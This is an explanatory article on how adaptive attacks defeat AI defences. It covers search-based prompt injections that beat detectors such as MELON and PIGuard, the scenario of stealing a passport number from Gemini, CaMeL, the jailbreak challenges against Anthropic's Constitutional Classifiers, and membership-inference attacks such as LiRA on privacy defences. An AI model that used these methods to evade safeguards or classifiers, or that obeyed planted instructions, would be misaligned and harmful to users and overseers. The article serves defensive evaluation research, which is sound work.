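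An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning beat the defence in every case. The team assigned the protected model to judge the sentiment of a text and tried to make it sort spam instead, then tried the reverse. The attack redefined the assigned task so that the model did the attacker's task while apparently still doing its own. The model did the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. The attacking model scored badly early in its training, then found a few texts that partly worked and improved quickly.

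MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction must have come from the material it read rather than from the user. A search conducted without information about MELON still succeeded in 76 percent of cases on Llama 3.3 70B, because it happened to find texts that triggered the action only in the first run. Once the model conducting the search had read the MELON paper and code, it looked for such texts deliberately and succeeded in 95 percent of cases, so keeping the design secret had prevented only about one in five attacks from succeeding.

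### Reading the figures

The table gives AgentDojo results from Nasr and colleagues. The "known attack" is the benchmark's fixed attack. Both attack columns give the share of cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's task.

| Defence | Protected model | User tasks completed | Known attack | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 28% | 99% |
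| Spotlighting | Meta SecAlign | 68% | 1% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | (is itself the model) | 73% | 2% (developers' figure) | 96% |
| Protect AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 0% | 89% |

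This table leaves out results for the other defences because the team followed each developer's own test where it could. The tests differ in task, attacker's goal and type of attack, so RPO's 98 percent can't be ranked against PIGuard's 71 percent.

The choice of model can matter as much as the defence. The known attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even undefended, while the search attack succeeded against the undefended model in 75 percent of cases. Spotlighting reduced that to 47 percent and PIGuard to 49, and the rate didn't exceed 81 percent with any defence tested on this model. The study's headline figure of "above 90%" for most defences therefore doesn't apply to GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger attack budget would raise the rate to that level, which is plausible, but they didn't show it. The Spotlighting result on GPT-5 Mini also looks like an exception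 to their claim that prompting defences add no robustness, although results varied a lot between search runs and they ran only one per case.

Human participants collectively succeeded on all 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both they and the search had attempted, while the search succeeded on 69 percent. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each combination and only one had to succeed. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search.

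### Separating adaptation from force

The retest replaced weak attacks with attacks that were both stronger and adapted, so it can't show how much the adaptation contributed. Two other studies come closer to isolating its effect.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on two agents built on small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B. The defences included detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of incoming text, and extra training. Without any defence, plain injections succeeded in 56 percent of 100 test cases on the Vicuna agent and 9 percent on the Llama agent. Adaptive attacks succeeded in more than half the cases for every combination of defence and agent tested. The Llama agent was therefore far more vulnerable to adaptive attacks with a defence than to plain injections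 without one.

Zhan's team also compared two versions of a gradient attack, one computed against the undefended agent and one adapted to the defence. One of the eight defences blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, such as the gibberish that gradient attacks usually produce. With this filter on the Vicuna agent, the ordinary version succeeded in 24 percent of cases and the adapted version in 76 percent. With paraphrasing as the defence on the Llama agent, the figures were 8 and 54 percent. Both versions had full access to the model, so most of the difference must come from adapting the attack to the defence.

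The study is limited to attackers with full access to the agent, the defence and the prompts. It tests each defence separately and doesn't measure how much the defences interfere with normal use.

Adapting can help attackers even without full access to the model. In the benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another and themselves in 21 scenarios, such as getting an assistant to approve a rejected conference paper. The attacking model receives only the defender's answers and the scorer's feedback. It gets up to 15 rounds and keeps a record of them all, while the defender starts each round with no record of the earlier ones. Each defender faced 315 contests, and the table shows the share that the attacker had won by a given round.

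| Round | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The ICML abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures for round 15, from 8.3 to 19.0 percent. Success was still rising when the contests ended, so the last row is not an upper limit.

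More rounds also give an attacker more chances to succeed by luck, and that alone could have caused the rise. To check, Jain and colleagues reran three scenarios with an attacker that had the same 15 attempts but couldn't see its earlier ones or the replies. It won none of 36 contests, while the attacker with a memory won 13 of 36. The samples are small, but the gap is too large to plausibly be luck. In another experiment, memory helped the defender too, and letting it remember the conversation cut attack success from 57 to 31 percent.

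### Are these attackers realistic?

Developers can object that no real attacker has unlimited computing power and full knowledge of a defence's design. Nasr and colleagues reply by citing Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even if attackers know how it works, and say they aim to find out whether a defence works at all.

Their own results are a better reply to most of the objection than the principle is. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. A hobbyist could run that many. Attackers didn't need to know the defence's design either, since the human participants beat every challenge without knowing what defence they faced, or whether there was one. The objection has more force against Zhan's study, because ordinary customers of a commercial model can't compute its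 gradients.

Real attackers have a harder time getting feedback. Someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox rarely sees how the agent reacted, let alone a detector's confidence score. The attacker can instead buy the same product, develop the attack on their own account, and send the finished text to the victim. In a relevant experiment, Jain and colleagues saved 62 successful sequences of messages and replayed them unchanged. The sequences worked in 67 percent of trials against the same model, but in only 12 percent against a different one. An attacker without feedback from the victim's system therefore loses some reliability, and loses much more if the attack was developed on a different model.

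A defence that eventually fails may still delay attackers. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, 11.1 percent of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, and 0.4 percent succeeded with MELON. That difference could help an operator who watches for repeated attempts. But with PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of successful submissions rose from 9.3 to 23.8 percent. PromptGuard is a detector and is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the rise probably reflects who took part and how often they resubmitted shorter versions of a working text to score more points. The same factors affect the MELON figures.

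### Graders that can be fooled

All these percentages depend on how attack success is judged. In jailbreak tests, another language model or classifier usually judges whether an answer is harmful. Adversarial examples can fool this grader as they can any other model, so an attack program that optimises for the grader's score may find answers that score highly but aren't harmful.

When Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ, they let the attacking model choose the target phrase as well as the attack. It scored highly by repeating a string many times, which makes a language model likely to echo the string but reveals nothing about the defence. The team therefore checked all its attacks by hand. AgentDojo's automatic checks also produced errors during the competition, and human judges had to settle appeals.

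Fixed scoring rules are harder to fool than a model acting as judge, but they also make errors. Jain and colleagues mostly check the output for specific things, such as a password or an "approved" verdict. Under their main rules, attackers won 108 of 945 contests. Under a broader rule that counts protected text anywhere in the answer, even inside a refusal, they won 152. The broader rule also reverses the order of two models, because attackers' wins rise from 25 to 48 against Claude Opus 4.6 but only from 30 to 34 against GPT-5.4. Some of the extra wins are answers that repeat a marker the attacker had supplied, which breaks the scenario's rule but reveals nothing new. However, the main rules miss some real leaks. In one scenario, a word in the protected email address itself triggers the filter meant to ignore refusals.

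Crashes can distort the count too. Jain's team also ran an open competition, and its original records listed 4,277 wins for attackers. The team removed 838 of these because the defending program had crashed.

### Defences built for adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues left out one promising group of defences. Systems such as CaMeL have the agent plan its actions from the user's request before it reads any untrusted material. An injection arrives too late to change the plan, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Nasr and colleagues caution that this design suits a limited range of tasks and makes the agent noticeably less useful. (Five of them also helped develop CaMeL.)

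A broader family of such systems moves enforcement out of the language model. An ordinary program checks each action the agent wants to take against fixed rules, so an attacker can't succeed just by persuading the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) says that several of these systems were reported to almost eliminate attacks on AgentDojo, which includes only static attacks. Most of the twelve retested defences also had near-zero attack success in their developers' own tests before they were retested, so a low rate on AgentDojo doesn't by itself show that this design holds up against an attacker who studies the rules.

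Defences inside the model have also changed. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the earlier failures partly to defences that recognise particular attack patterns rather than checking whether an instruction is relevant to the user's task. Their method, RETA, trains the model to reason about that relevance each time a tool returns something. The training examples come from a simulated attacker that is rewarded for variety, which brings the training closer to the kind that worked for images.

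Simpler measures can also help against some attacks. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defenders' prompts, telling them to trust the original material over later additions that contradict it. Over six scenarios, attack success fell from 41 to 26 percent. The paragraph stopped every attack in two scenarios that relied on invented authority, where attackers had won 23 of 90 contests without it, but made no difference in a scenario about leaking a password. In the open competition, where every team defended the same small model, attack success varied by about 24 percentage points between defences, even excluding the two that crashed most often. Median performance on harmless requests stayed above 96 percent.

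RETA has the best published results of the new defences that work inside the model. The results come from its developers, He and colleagues, who tested it with six adaptive attacks that had no access to the model's internals. Each attack succeeded less than 10 percent of the time, and the average success rates on the two protected models were 2.92 and 3.75 percent. Tests without inside access can miss weaknesses. In the 2025 retest, a search without access to the model's parameters missed nearly a third of the cases that people broke.

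## Two deployed defences: Gemini against prompt injection, Claude against dangerous misuse

Google and Anthropic have each tested a defence meant for a commercial product against adaptive attackers and published the results. Google trained its Gemini models to ignore instructions that outsiders plant in a user's email or calendar. Anthropic put filters around Claude to keep users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of the academic defences in the 2025 retest had not faced a serious test of this kind before publication. Nearly all the figures below come from the two companies, and the main outside check comes from the UK AI Security Institute.

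### Stealing a passport number from Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacks its own models. In a typical test, a user has mentioned a passport number earlier in the conversation and now asks Gemini to summarise the latest email, which comes from the attacker. The attack succeeds only if Gemini makes a working call to its email function that sends the correct number to the attacker's address. Another version uses a shared calendar event instead of an email.

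The attacker can't see the conversation and doesn't know the number, so a single planted text has to work on many different users. For each scenario, the team generated 2,000 synthetic conversations, developed the attack on some of them and measured it on others. The success rate is the share of unseen conversations in which the best text extracted the number. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program an easier task, because it could write a new text for every case.

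Three programs wrote the planted texts. Two of them receive an estimate of how likely Gemini is to make the forbidden function call. In *Actor-Critic*, one language model writes a text and another uses that estimate to suggest improvements. *Beam Search* starts with a plain demand, adds random tokens and keeps the ones that raise the probability. The third program, *TAP* (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), receives only Gemini's output. It measures progress by counting the edits needed to turn that output into the forbidden call.

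The team first attacked a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defence against prompt injection. They varied the kind of private data, the format of the message and the function under attack. In every setting, at least one attack program succeeded in more than 70 percent of test conversations. Developing a highly successful text cost less than $10.

### Adding defences from outside

Shi and colleagues then tried eight defences on Gemini 2.0, one at a time, in the calendar scenario. Four changed the prompt and four tried to detect the attack. The team tested each defence with texts developed against the undefended model, then let the programs develop new ones with the defence running.

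The adapted texts did at least as well as the old ones in 16 of the 24 combinations of program and defence, and worse in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the programs a confusing signal without making the model safer, much as hidden gradients did with image classifiers. An attacker can try both kinds of text, so the fair score for a defence is the worse of its two results.

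The simplest defence, which adds a warning after the retrieved material telling the model not to reveal the user's private information, did unusually well. TAP, adapted to this warning, succeeded in 10.8 percent of cases. But users sometimes want an agent to pass on private information, for example to a travel agent, and the warning interferes with such requests. Shi and colleagues also think the warning probably suits their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra function call, and may do worse against an attack with several steps.

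### Retraining Gemini

Google also wanted a model that would recognise injections without outside help. The team collected successful injections with its attack programs and used a language model to write thousands of variations on them. To get examples of good behaviour, they ran the same conversations with the warning in place and kept the responses that did the user's task and ignored the attacker's. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples and added a round of reinforcement learning. The training data included attacks on the email function but none on the calendar function, which they reserved for testing.

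The table shows how often each program obtained the passport number, with no outside defence running.

| Scenario | Attack program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

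The average success rate across the six rows fell from 89 to 42 percent. Shi and colleagues report this as a reduction of about 47 percent, which is correct if they mean percentage points. But an attacker would pick the best program, and retraining helped a good deal against that program in the email scenario and hardly at all in the calendar scenario.

Beam Search's score of zero is also weaker evidence for the defence than it looks, because TAP outperformed both of the other attacks despite having less information. As with thermometer encoding, this is a sign that the better-informed attacks were weak.

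Before running these tests, Shi and colleagues had tried 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0. These worked 92 percent of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5. They say that if they had stopped there, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

When Shi and colleagues put the warning back and attacked Gemini 2.5 with TAP in the calendar scenario, the success rate dropped to 6.2 percent. The rate had been 10.8 percent for Gemini 2.0 with only the warning and 94.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 with only the retraining, so the warning seems to account for most of the reduction. They conclude more generally that a model needs several layers of defence.

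Retraining seems to have done little harm to the model's usefulness. Google found no noticeable loss on other tasks, and the retrained model matched other leading models on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. Greater ability alone had not made models more secure. In tests going back to early 2024, models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack.

These are Google's own figures for the bare model. The Gemini that customers use has further safeguards around it, so real attacks may succeed less often. On the other hand, the team trained and tested with the same attack programs, and a new kind of attack could do better. Nasr and colleagues later succeeded in every case against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, though on the easier task of writing a separate text for each case. (Nasr and Sitawarin worked on both studies.)

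### CaMeL takes the decision away from the model

However well Google trains Gemini, the model still has to decide whether a sentence in an email is an instruction to follow. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system meant to make that decision unnecessary by planning before it reads any untrusted material. A language model turns the user's request into a short program, which ordinary software then runs. If the request is "summarise my last email", the program fetches the email, has a model summarise it and shows the user the result. The program has no step for sending anything, so a planted instruction to send a passport number has no effect.

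Other requests require the program to include a sending step that depends on untrusted text. For example, the user may want to send a report to an address that appears in a colleague's email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a separate analysis of the system for business use, explains that CaMeL labels data by origin and checks each tool call against a policy before carrying it out. The policy might forbid sending confidential files to an address that came from an outsider.

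If the software and the policy are correct, no wording in an email can add a step to the program or bypass a check. This is a stronger claim than any success rate because it doesn't depend on which attacks somebody tried. It is also narrower, since the attacker can still lie in the email and distort the summary that the user reads. People also have to write the policies, and a careless policy will permit a harmful call.

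The software may also fall short of the design. CaMeL writes its programs in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that some of Python's features make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a purpose-built language with simpler rules.

CaMeL also reduces usefulness, noticeably so according to Nasr and colleagues. One reason is that it prevents an email from determining the plan, which is what a user wants when they say "do whatever is on the list Anna sent me". Shi and colleagues, four of whom also worked on CaMeL, recommend using such a system together with a retrained model.

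### How Anthropic trains Claude's filters

CaMeL treats only the user as trusted, so it doesn't help when the user is the attacker. If someone asks Claude how to make a chemical weapon, there is no instruction hidden in an email to guard against. The developer has to judge whether the request or the answer is dangerous.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the filters Anthropic built for this purpose. The team starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what Claude may and may not help with. For example, Claude may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes questions and answers for each category. Programs translate and paraphrase them, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and generate further attacks.

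Anthropic trains two classifiers on this material, along with a large amount of harmless text. One checks what the user writes, and the other checks Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it mid-sentence. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can amend the constitution and generate new training data from it.

The filters are mainly meant to prevent a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues reason that a novice would need one to make a weapon, because the process takes many steps and a novice can't tell a good answer from a bad one, so occasional or vague answers are of limited use.

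### Two challenges, one winner

For its first challenge, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs rewards programmes for finding security flaws. About 183 took an active part. They received ten forbidden questions and a description of the system, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. (The central estimate is 4,720 hours, but it relies partly on what participants said about their own time.)

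They submitted 113 reports, none of which counted as a universal jailbreak, even though an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One report appeared to succeed because a software error let some text through after the filter had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues didn't count that as a failure of the filter, which is reasonable, though a real attacker would still have received the text.

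This prototype was useless as a product because it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's website, so the team built a more lenient version. The new version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7 percent more computing than Claude without filters.

But the 3,000 hours of attacks had targeted the prototype. For the usable version, Anthropic's main evidence at first was an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, in which the filters cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. The evaluation was still static, although some of these prompts were designed to get around such filters.

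In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a Claude model guarded by the filters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web announcement of the research, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. For the first five days, nobody got past the filters on all eight. In the last two days, four participants did, one with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal and another with one it considered borderline. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

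In some ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, but a real weapon-maker would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged for the whole week, whereas normally it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and fix any weakness it found.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for universal jailbreaks. He thought an attack that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The first challenge produced nine reports of such attacks, each with reasonably detailed answers to more than six of the ten questions.

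Sharma and colleagues offer a simple model of why partial success might not be enough. Suppose a process has ten steps and an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer for each. The chance of getting all ten is then

$$0.6^{10}\approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6 percent. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult, and Sharma and colleagues present it only as an illustration. In reality an attacker could look up a missing step elsewhere, and a trained chemist may need help with only one. Willison's objection therefore seems right about skilled attackers, even if Anthropic's measure suits novices.

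### Later versions of the filters

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing exposed weaknesses in checking questions and answers separately. They replaced the two filters with an *exchange classifier*, which reads each answer together with the question. This worked better but needed 50% more computing.

To save computing, they first run a lightweight filter, which passes only suspicious conversations to the more compute-intensive one. In the latest version, the first filter is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to Claude's internal activations, which are numbers the computer has to calculate anyway to produce the answer. The probe passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic.

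Paid testers attacked all four versions. In the table, a "serious weakness" is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. A universal jailbreak is an attack that did this for all eight.

| Version | Attack queries | Serious weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks | Live traffic refused | Computing cost (old filters = 100) |
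|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two-stage with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort, although participants in the programme found none. The count of zero for the latest version, after 1,736 hours of attacks, may also depend on who the attackers were.

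Cunningham and colleagues call the latest version the most robust of the four, but the evidence for a ranking is weak. If that version were no better than the separate filters, the expected number of serious weaknesses found in 198,000 queries would be about 3.7. The chance of finding one or none would still be about 12 percent, assuming discoveries are independent random events. The team also changed the questions, the rewards and the Claude model behind the filters between some of the tests.

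The savings are much clearer. Anthropic says the latest version needs about 1 percent more computing. The company also advertises an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 percent in 2025 to 0.05 percent now. Compared with the separate filters in the table, the drop is about a third.

### The price of strictness

Sharma and colleagues used a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent as one of their limits when deciding how strict to make the filters. A filter with that rate blocks 5,000 of every million harmless requests.

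Now suppose that attackers send another 100 requests and the filter blocks 95 of them. It has now blocked 5,095 requests, and fewer than 2 percent of those were attacks. Dangerous requests are rare, so even a good filter will mostly block innocent people, and an operator who investigated everyone it blocked would mostly be investigating innocent people.

At the refusal rates Anthropic reports, the prototype would block 440,000 of every million requests, the early 2025 version 3,800, and the latest version 500. These figures may slightly overstate the false alarms, because some of the blocked requests may have been dangerous.

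The average false-alarm rate also understates how often people with harmless scientific questions, such as chemistry students, are flagged. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false alarms on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external filters did.

As with the mail filter, a claim about how many attacks a defence stops means little without its false-alarm rate at the same setting. Cunningham's team set most of its filters to refuse about 0.1 percent of a public collection of chatbot conversations, which makes it fairer to compare them.

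### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures safeguards by how long its own experts take to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart and reports that finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one as on the other. The Institute also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

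A ratio doesn't show how high the barrier is. Forty times ten minutes is still less than seven hours, which is one working day.

In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the Institute's Xander Davies said his team needed about 5 hours to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers had put most of their effort into a few dangerous subjects, so a single robustness figure for a whole model would be misleading.

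Jailbreaks could still be developed quickly in 2026. The Decoder, a news site, reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking the final version. In February 2026, the Institute also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

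These hours are not comparable with the thousands in Anthropic's challenges, because the Institute counts the time until a skilled team succeeds, while Anthropic adds up everyone's time, including that of people who failed. The nearest equivalent in Anthropic's data is the average of 27 hours that testers said they needed for each of the four universal jailbreaks of the separate filters. The only universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Both times are long compared with 10 minutes, but a determined person could spend either within a month.

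### Failed defences or expensive attacks?

By a strict standard, all these defences fail, because a determined attacker still gets through. Developers prefer to say that the defences work by making attacks harder, as locks and safes do. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harder attacks become, how much the attacker stands to gain, and whether a successful attack can be reused.

For Gemini, the published figures only modestly support the developers' interpretation. In the calendar scenario, retraining did not increase the number of queries TAP needed to find its best text. It needed 4,320 against Gemini 2.0 and 2,160 against the retrained Gemini 2.5, where the text still worked 94.6 percent of the time. In the email scenario, retraining nearly halved the success rate, which is a useful improvement, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time.

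The attacker can also send the same text to any number of people. Even at the 6.2 percent success rate with the warning added, an attacker who reached 10,000 users in the situation Google tested would collect about 620 passport numbers, unless the product's other safeguards stopped the messages. CaMeL's approach has the advantage here, because sending more copies of an email doesn't help the attacker if the program has no step that an email can trigger.

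The case for Claude's filters is better. Few people want to build a chemical weapon, and those without training are unlikely to spend weeks on a jailbreak whose results they can't check. Filters that take an expert 30 or 100 hours to bypass could stop many of them, but would at most delay a government or a well-funded group.

Jailbreaks can also spread. Once an expert posts one online, a novice can copy it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. The protection then depends on how quickly Anthropic notices and responds. The February 2025 challenge couldn't test this because the company deliberately left the filters unchanged for the week.

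## Privacy protections and the legal test of anonymity

A privacy attack harms people whose records were used to train a model, many of whom have never used the model. Developers have several ways to protect these people and a legal reason to claim that the protection works, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information. A developer who can show that a model is anonymous avoids many duties under the regulation.

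### How a model gives away its training data

Training lowers a model's error on the records it learns from. For most records, the model does this by learning a general pattern, such as what a cat looks like across thousands of cat photos. But if a single photo shows a ship on dry land, the model may get it right only by storing something specific to that photo. It will then be more confident about that photo than about a similar one it never saw.

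In *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), France's data protection authority, the CNIL, gives the example of a company that trains a neural network on the electricity use of several households to recognise which appliances are running. If only a few of those households own a certain appliance, the network may be noticeably more confident about their data than about data from households it wasn't trained on. Anyone who can query the network could use that difference to work out which households took part.

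### Membership inference, step by step

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced the best-known method of membership inference, the Likelihood Ratio Attack or LiRA. For a classifier and a record that may have been in its training data, it works as follows:

1. The attacker gathers data similar to the target's training data and trains many *shadow models* on random samples of it. Some of the samples include the record in question and the rest leave it out.
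2. The attacker shows the record to every shadow model, notes the probability $p$ that each gives to the correct label, and converts it to a score, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. These scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the record, and another to the scores from models trained without it.
4. The attacker shows the record to the target model, gets a score $s$, and compares how well the two curves explain it:

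$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal{N}(s\mid\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s\mid\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the centre and spread of each curve. If $\Lambda$ exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

Suppose shadow models trained with a certain photo typically give its label a probability of 0.99, and those trained without it typically give 0.60. The curves are then centred at about 4.6 and 0.4. Suppose also that both have a spread of 1 and that the target model gives the label a probability of 0.98. The score is then about 3.9, which is some 340 times more likely if the photo was in the training data than if it was not. For an ordinary cat photo, both groups of shadow models might give 0.98, and the attacker would learn nothing from the same output. Early attacks used a single threshold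 for every record, so they missed this distinction.

LiRA was still the usual benchmark in 2026. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes it as the leading attack for someone who sees only a model's outputs, and adds that full access to the model helps surprisingly little. A version that requires less computation uses only shadow models trained without the record. However, *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) points out that the attacker needs to know a good deal about how the developer trained the target, including its architecture and settings.

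### Why an average hides the people most exposed

Researchers used to report how often an attack guessed right. Suppose two attackers try to guess which of 2,000 people were among the 1,000 patients whose data a hospital used to train a model. The first is right 55 percent of the time but is never sure about anyone. The second identifies ten patients with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, so it is right about 50 percent of the time. The first attack looks worse for privacy when judged by accuracy, but only the second reveals with certainty that any particular patient's data was used.

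Carlini, Chien and colleagues therefore recommend two other numbers. The *true-positive rate* is the share of members that the attack correctly identifies as members, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of non-members that it wrongly identifies as members. The tester tunes the attack so that its false-positive rate is at most 0.1 percent, then reports the true-positive rate. If the second attacker names only the ten patients, the true-positive rate is 1 percent and the false-positive rate is zero. Most earlier attacks did poorly on this measure, and LiRA did about ten times better.

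Even this measure can hide a total loss of privacy for one person. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame", which reveals whether one particular person was in the training data and nothing about anyone else. In a test on 50,000 records, an attack on it would have a true-positive rate at most 0.002 percentage points above its false-positive rate. The defence would therefore look nearly perfect, and adding more records to the test would make it look even better.

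Real models show a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the training images in CIFAR-10, the collection of small photos used in the image-classifier retests. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, LiRA identified 4 percent of members overall. When they calculated this detection rate separately for each image, it reached 99.9 percent for the most exposed one. The exposed images were mostly unusual, such as an aeroplane without wings or a photo of people labelled "truck".

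### Five privacy defences under a stronger test

Training 20,000 models for every defence is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues trained 64 per defence and planted 500 *canaries*, records chosen to be about as exposed as the most exposed natural record. Photos with random wrong labels make good canaries for ordinary training, because a model trained on a frog labelled "truck" will tend to classify it as a truck, while a model trained without that photo will classify it as a frog.

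They tested five defences that offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy. If a defence had privacy settings, they tuned them while keeping accuracy at 88 percent or more. Testing some of the defences also required a new attack.

The HAMP defence replaces the model's confidence with random numbers that leave the order of the classes unchanged. The LiRA attack depends on confidence, so it identified only 2.1 percent of the ordinary images used in training. Aerni and colleagues ignored the confidence and checked whether the model still labelled 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image correctly, which it does more reliably for images it trained on. This simple change nearly tripled the leakage they measured.

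SELENA trains several "teacher" models on overlapping parts of the data. A "student" model then learns about each image only from teachers that were not trained on it. SELENA's developers had proved that this reveals nothing about a record to someone who queries the teachers on that record alone. The proof does not account for near-duplicates. A teacher trained on a mislabeled photo can give the same wrong label to a near-duplicate, and the student then learns that label. CIFAR-10 contains such pairs, although the developers thought they were unlikely in practice. With canaries built from these pairs, the attack found 52.7 percent of members. The near-duplicate was in the training data only half the time in that test, and the attack worked almost perfectly when it was always included.

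Another approach is to train the final model entirely on synthetic images, which some researchers had argued was private because the synthetic images didn't look like the real ones. It was among the most private of the five on ordinary photos, but the attack found 72.2 percent of members on mislabelled photos, the second-worst result. RelaxLoss, which stops the model from fitting its training data too closely, also failed against plain LiRA when the test used mislabelled photos.

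The fifth defence learns visual features from unlabelled images before it sees any labels, so wrong labels did not affect it. But an attacker with access to the feature-learning part of the model found up to 65 percent of the photos that came from a different collection.

Across the five defences, the new tests found between 2 and more than 50 times as much leakage as a test on ordinary images. The study covers only one image collection, CIFAR-10, and its attackers had shadow models trained on nearly the same data as the target, an advantage real attackers would often lack. The canaries are also artificial, although mislabelled photos in CIFAR-10 suggest that real data contains people who are just as exposed.

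### Data that unlearning failed to remove

Someone may ask a company to delete their data after the company has trained a model on it. Retraining the model without that record would remove its influence, but retraining is expensive. *Unlearning* methods instead adjust the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the record. Testers can check whether this worked in much the same way as LiRA, by comparing the adjusted model with models that were never trained on the record.

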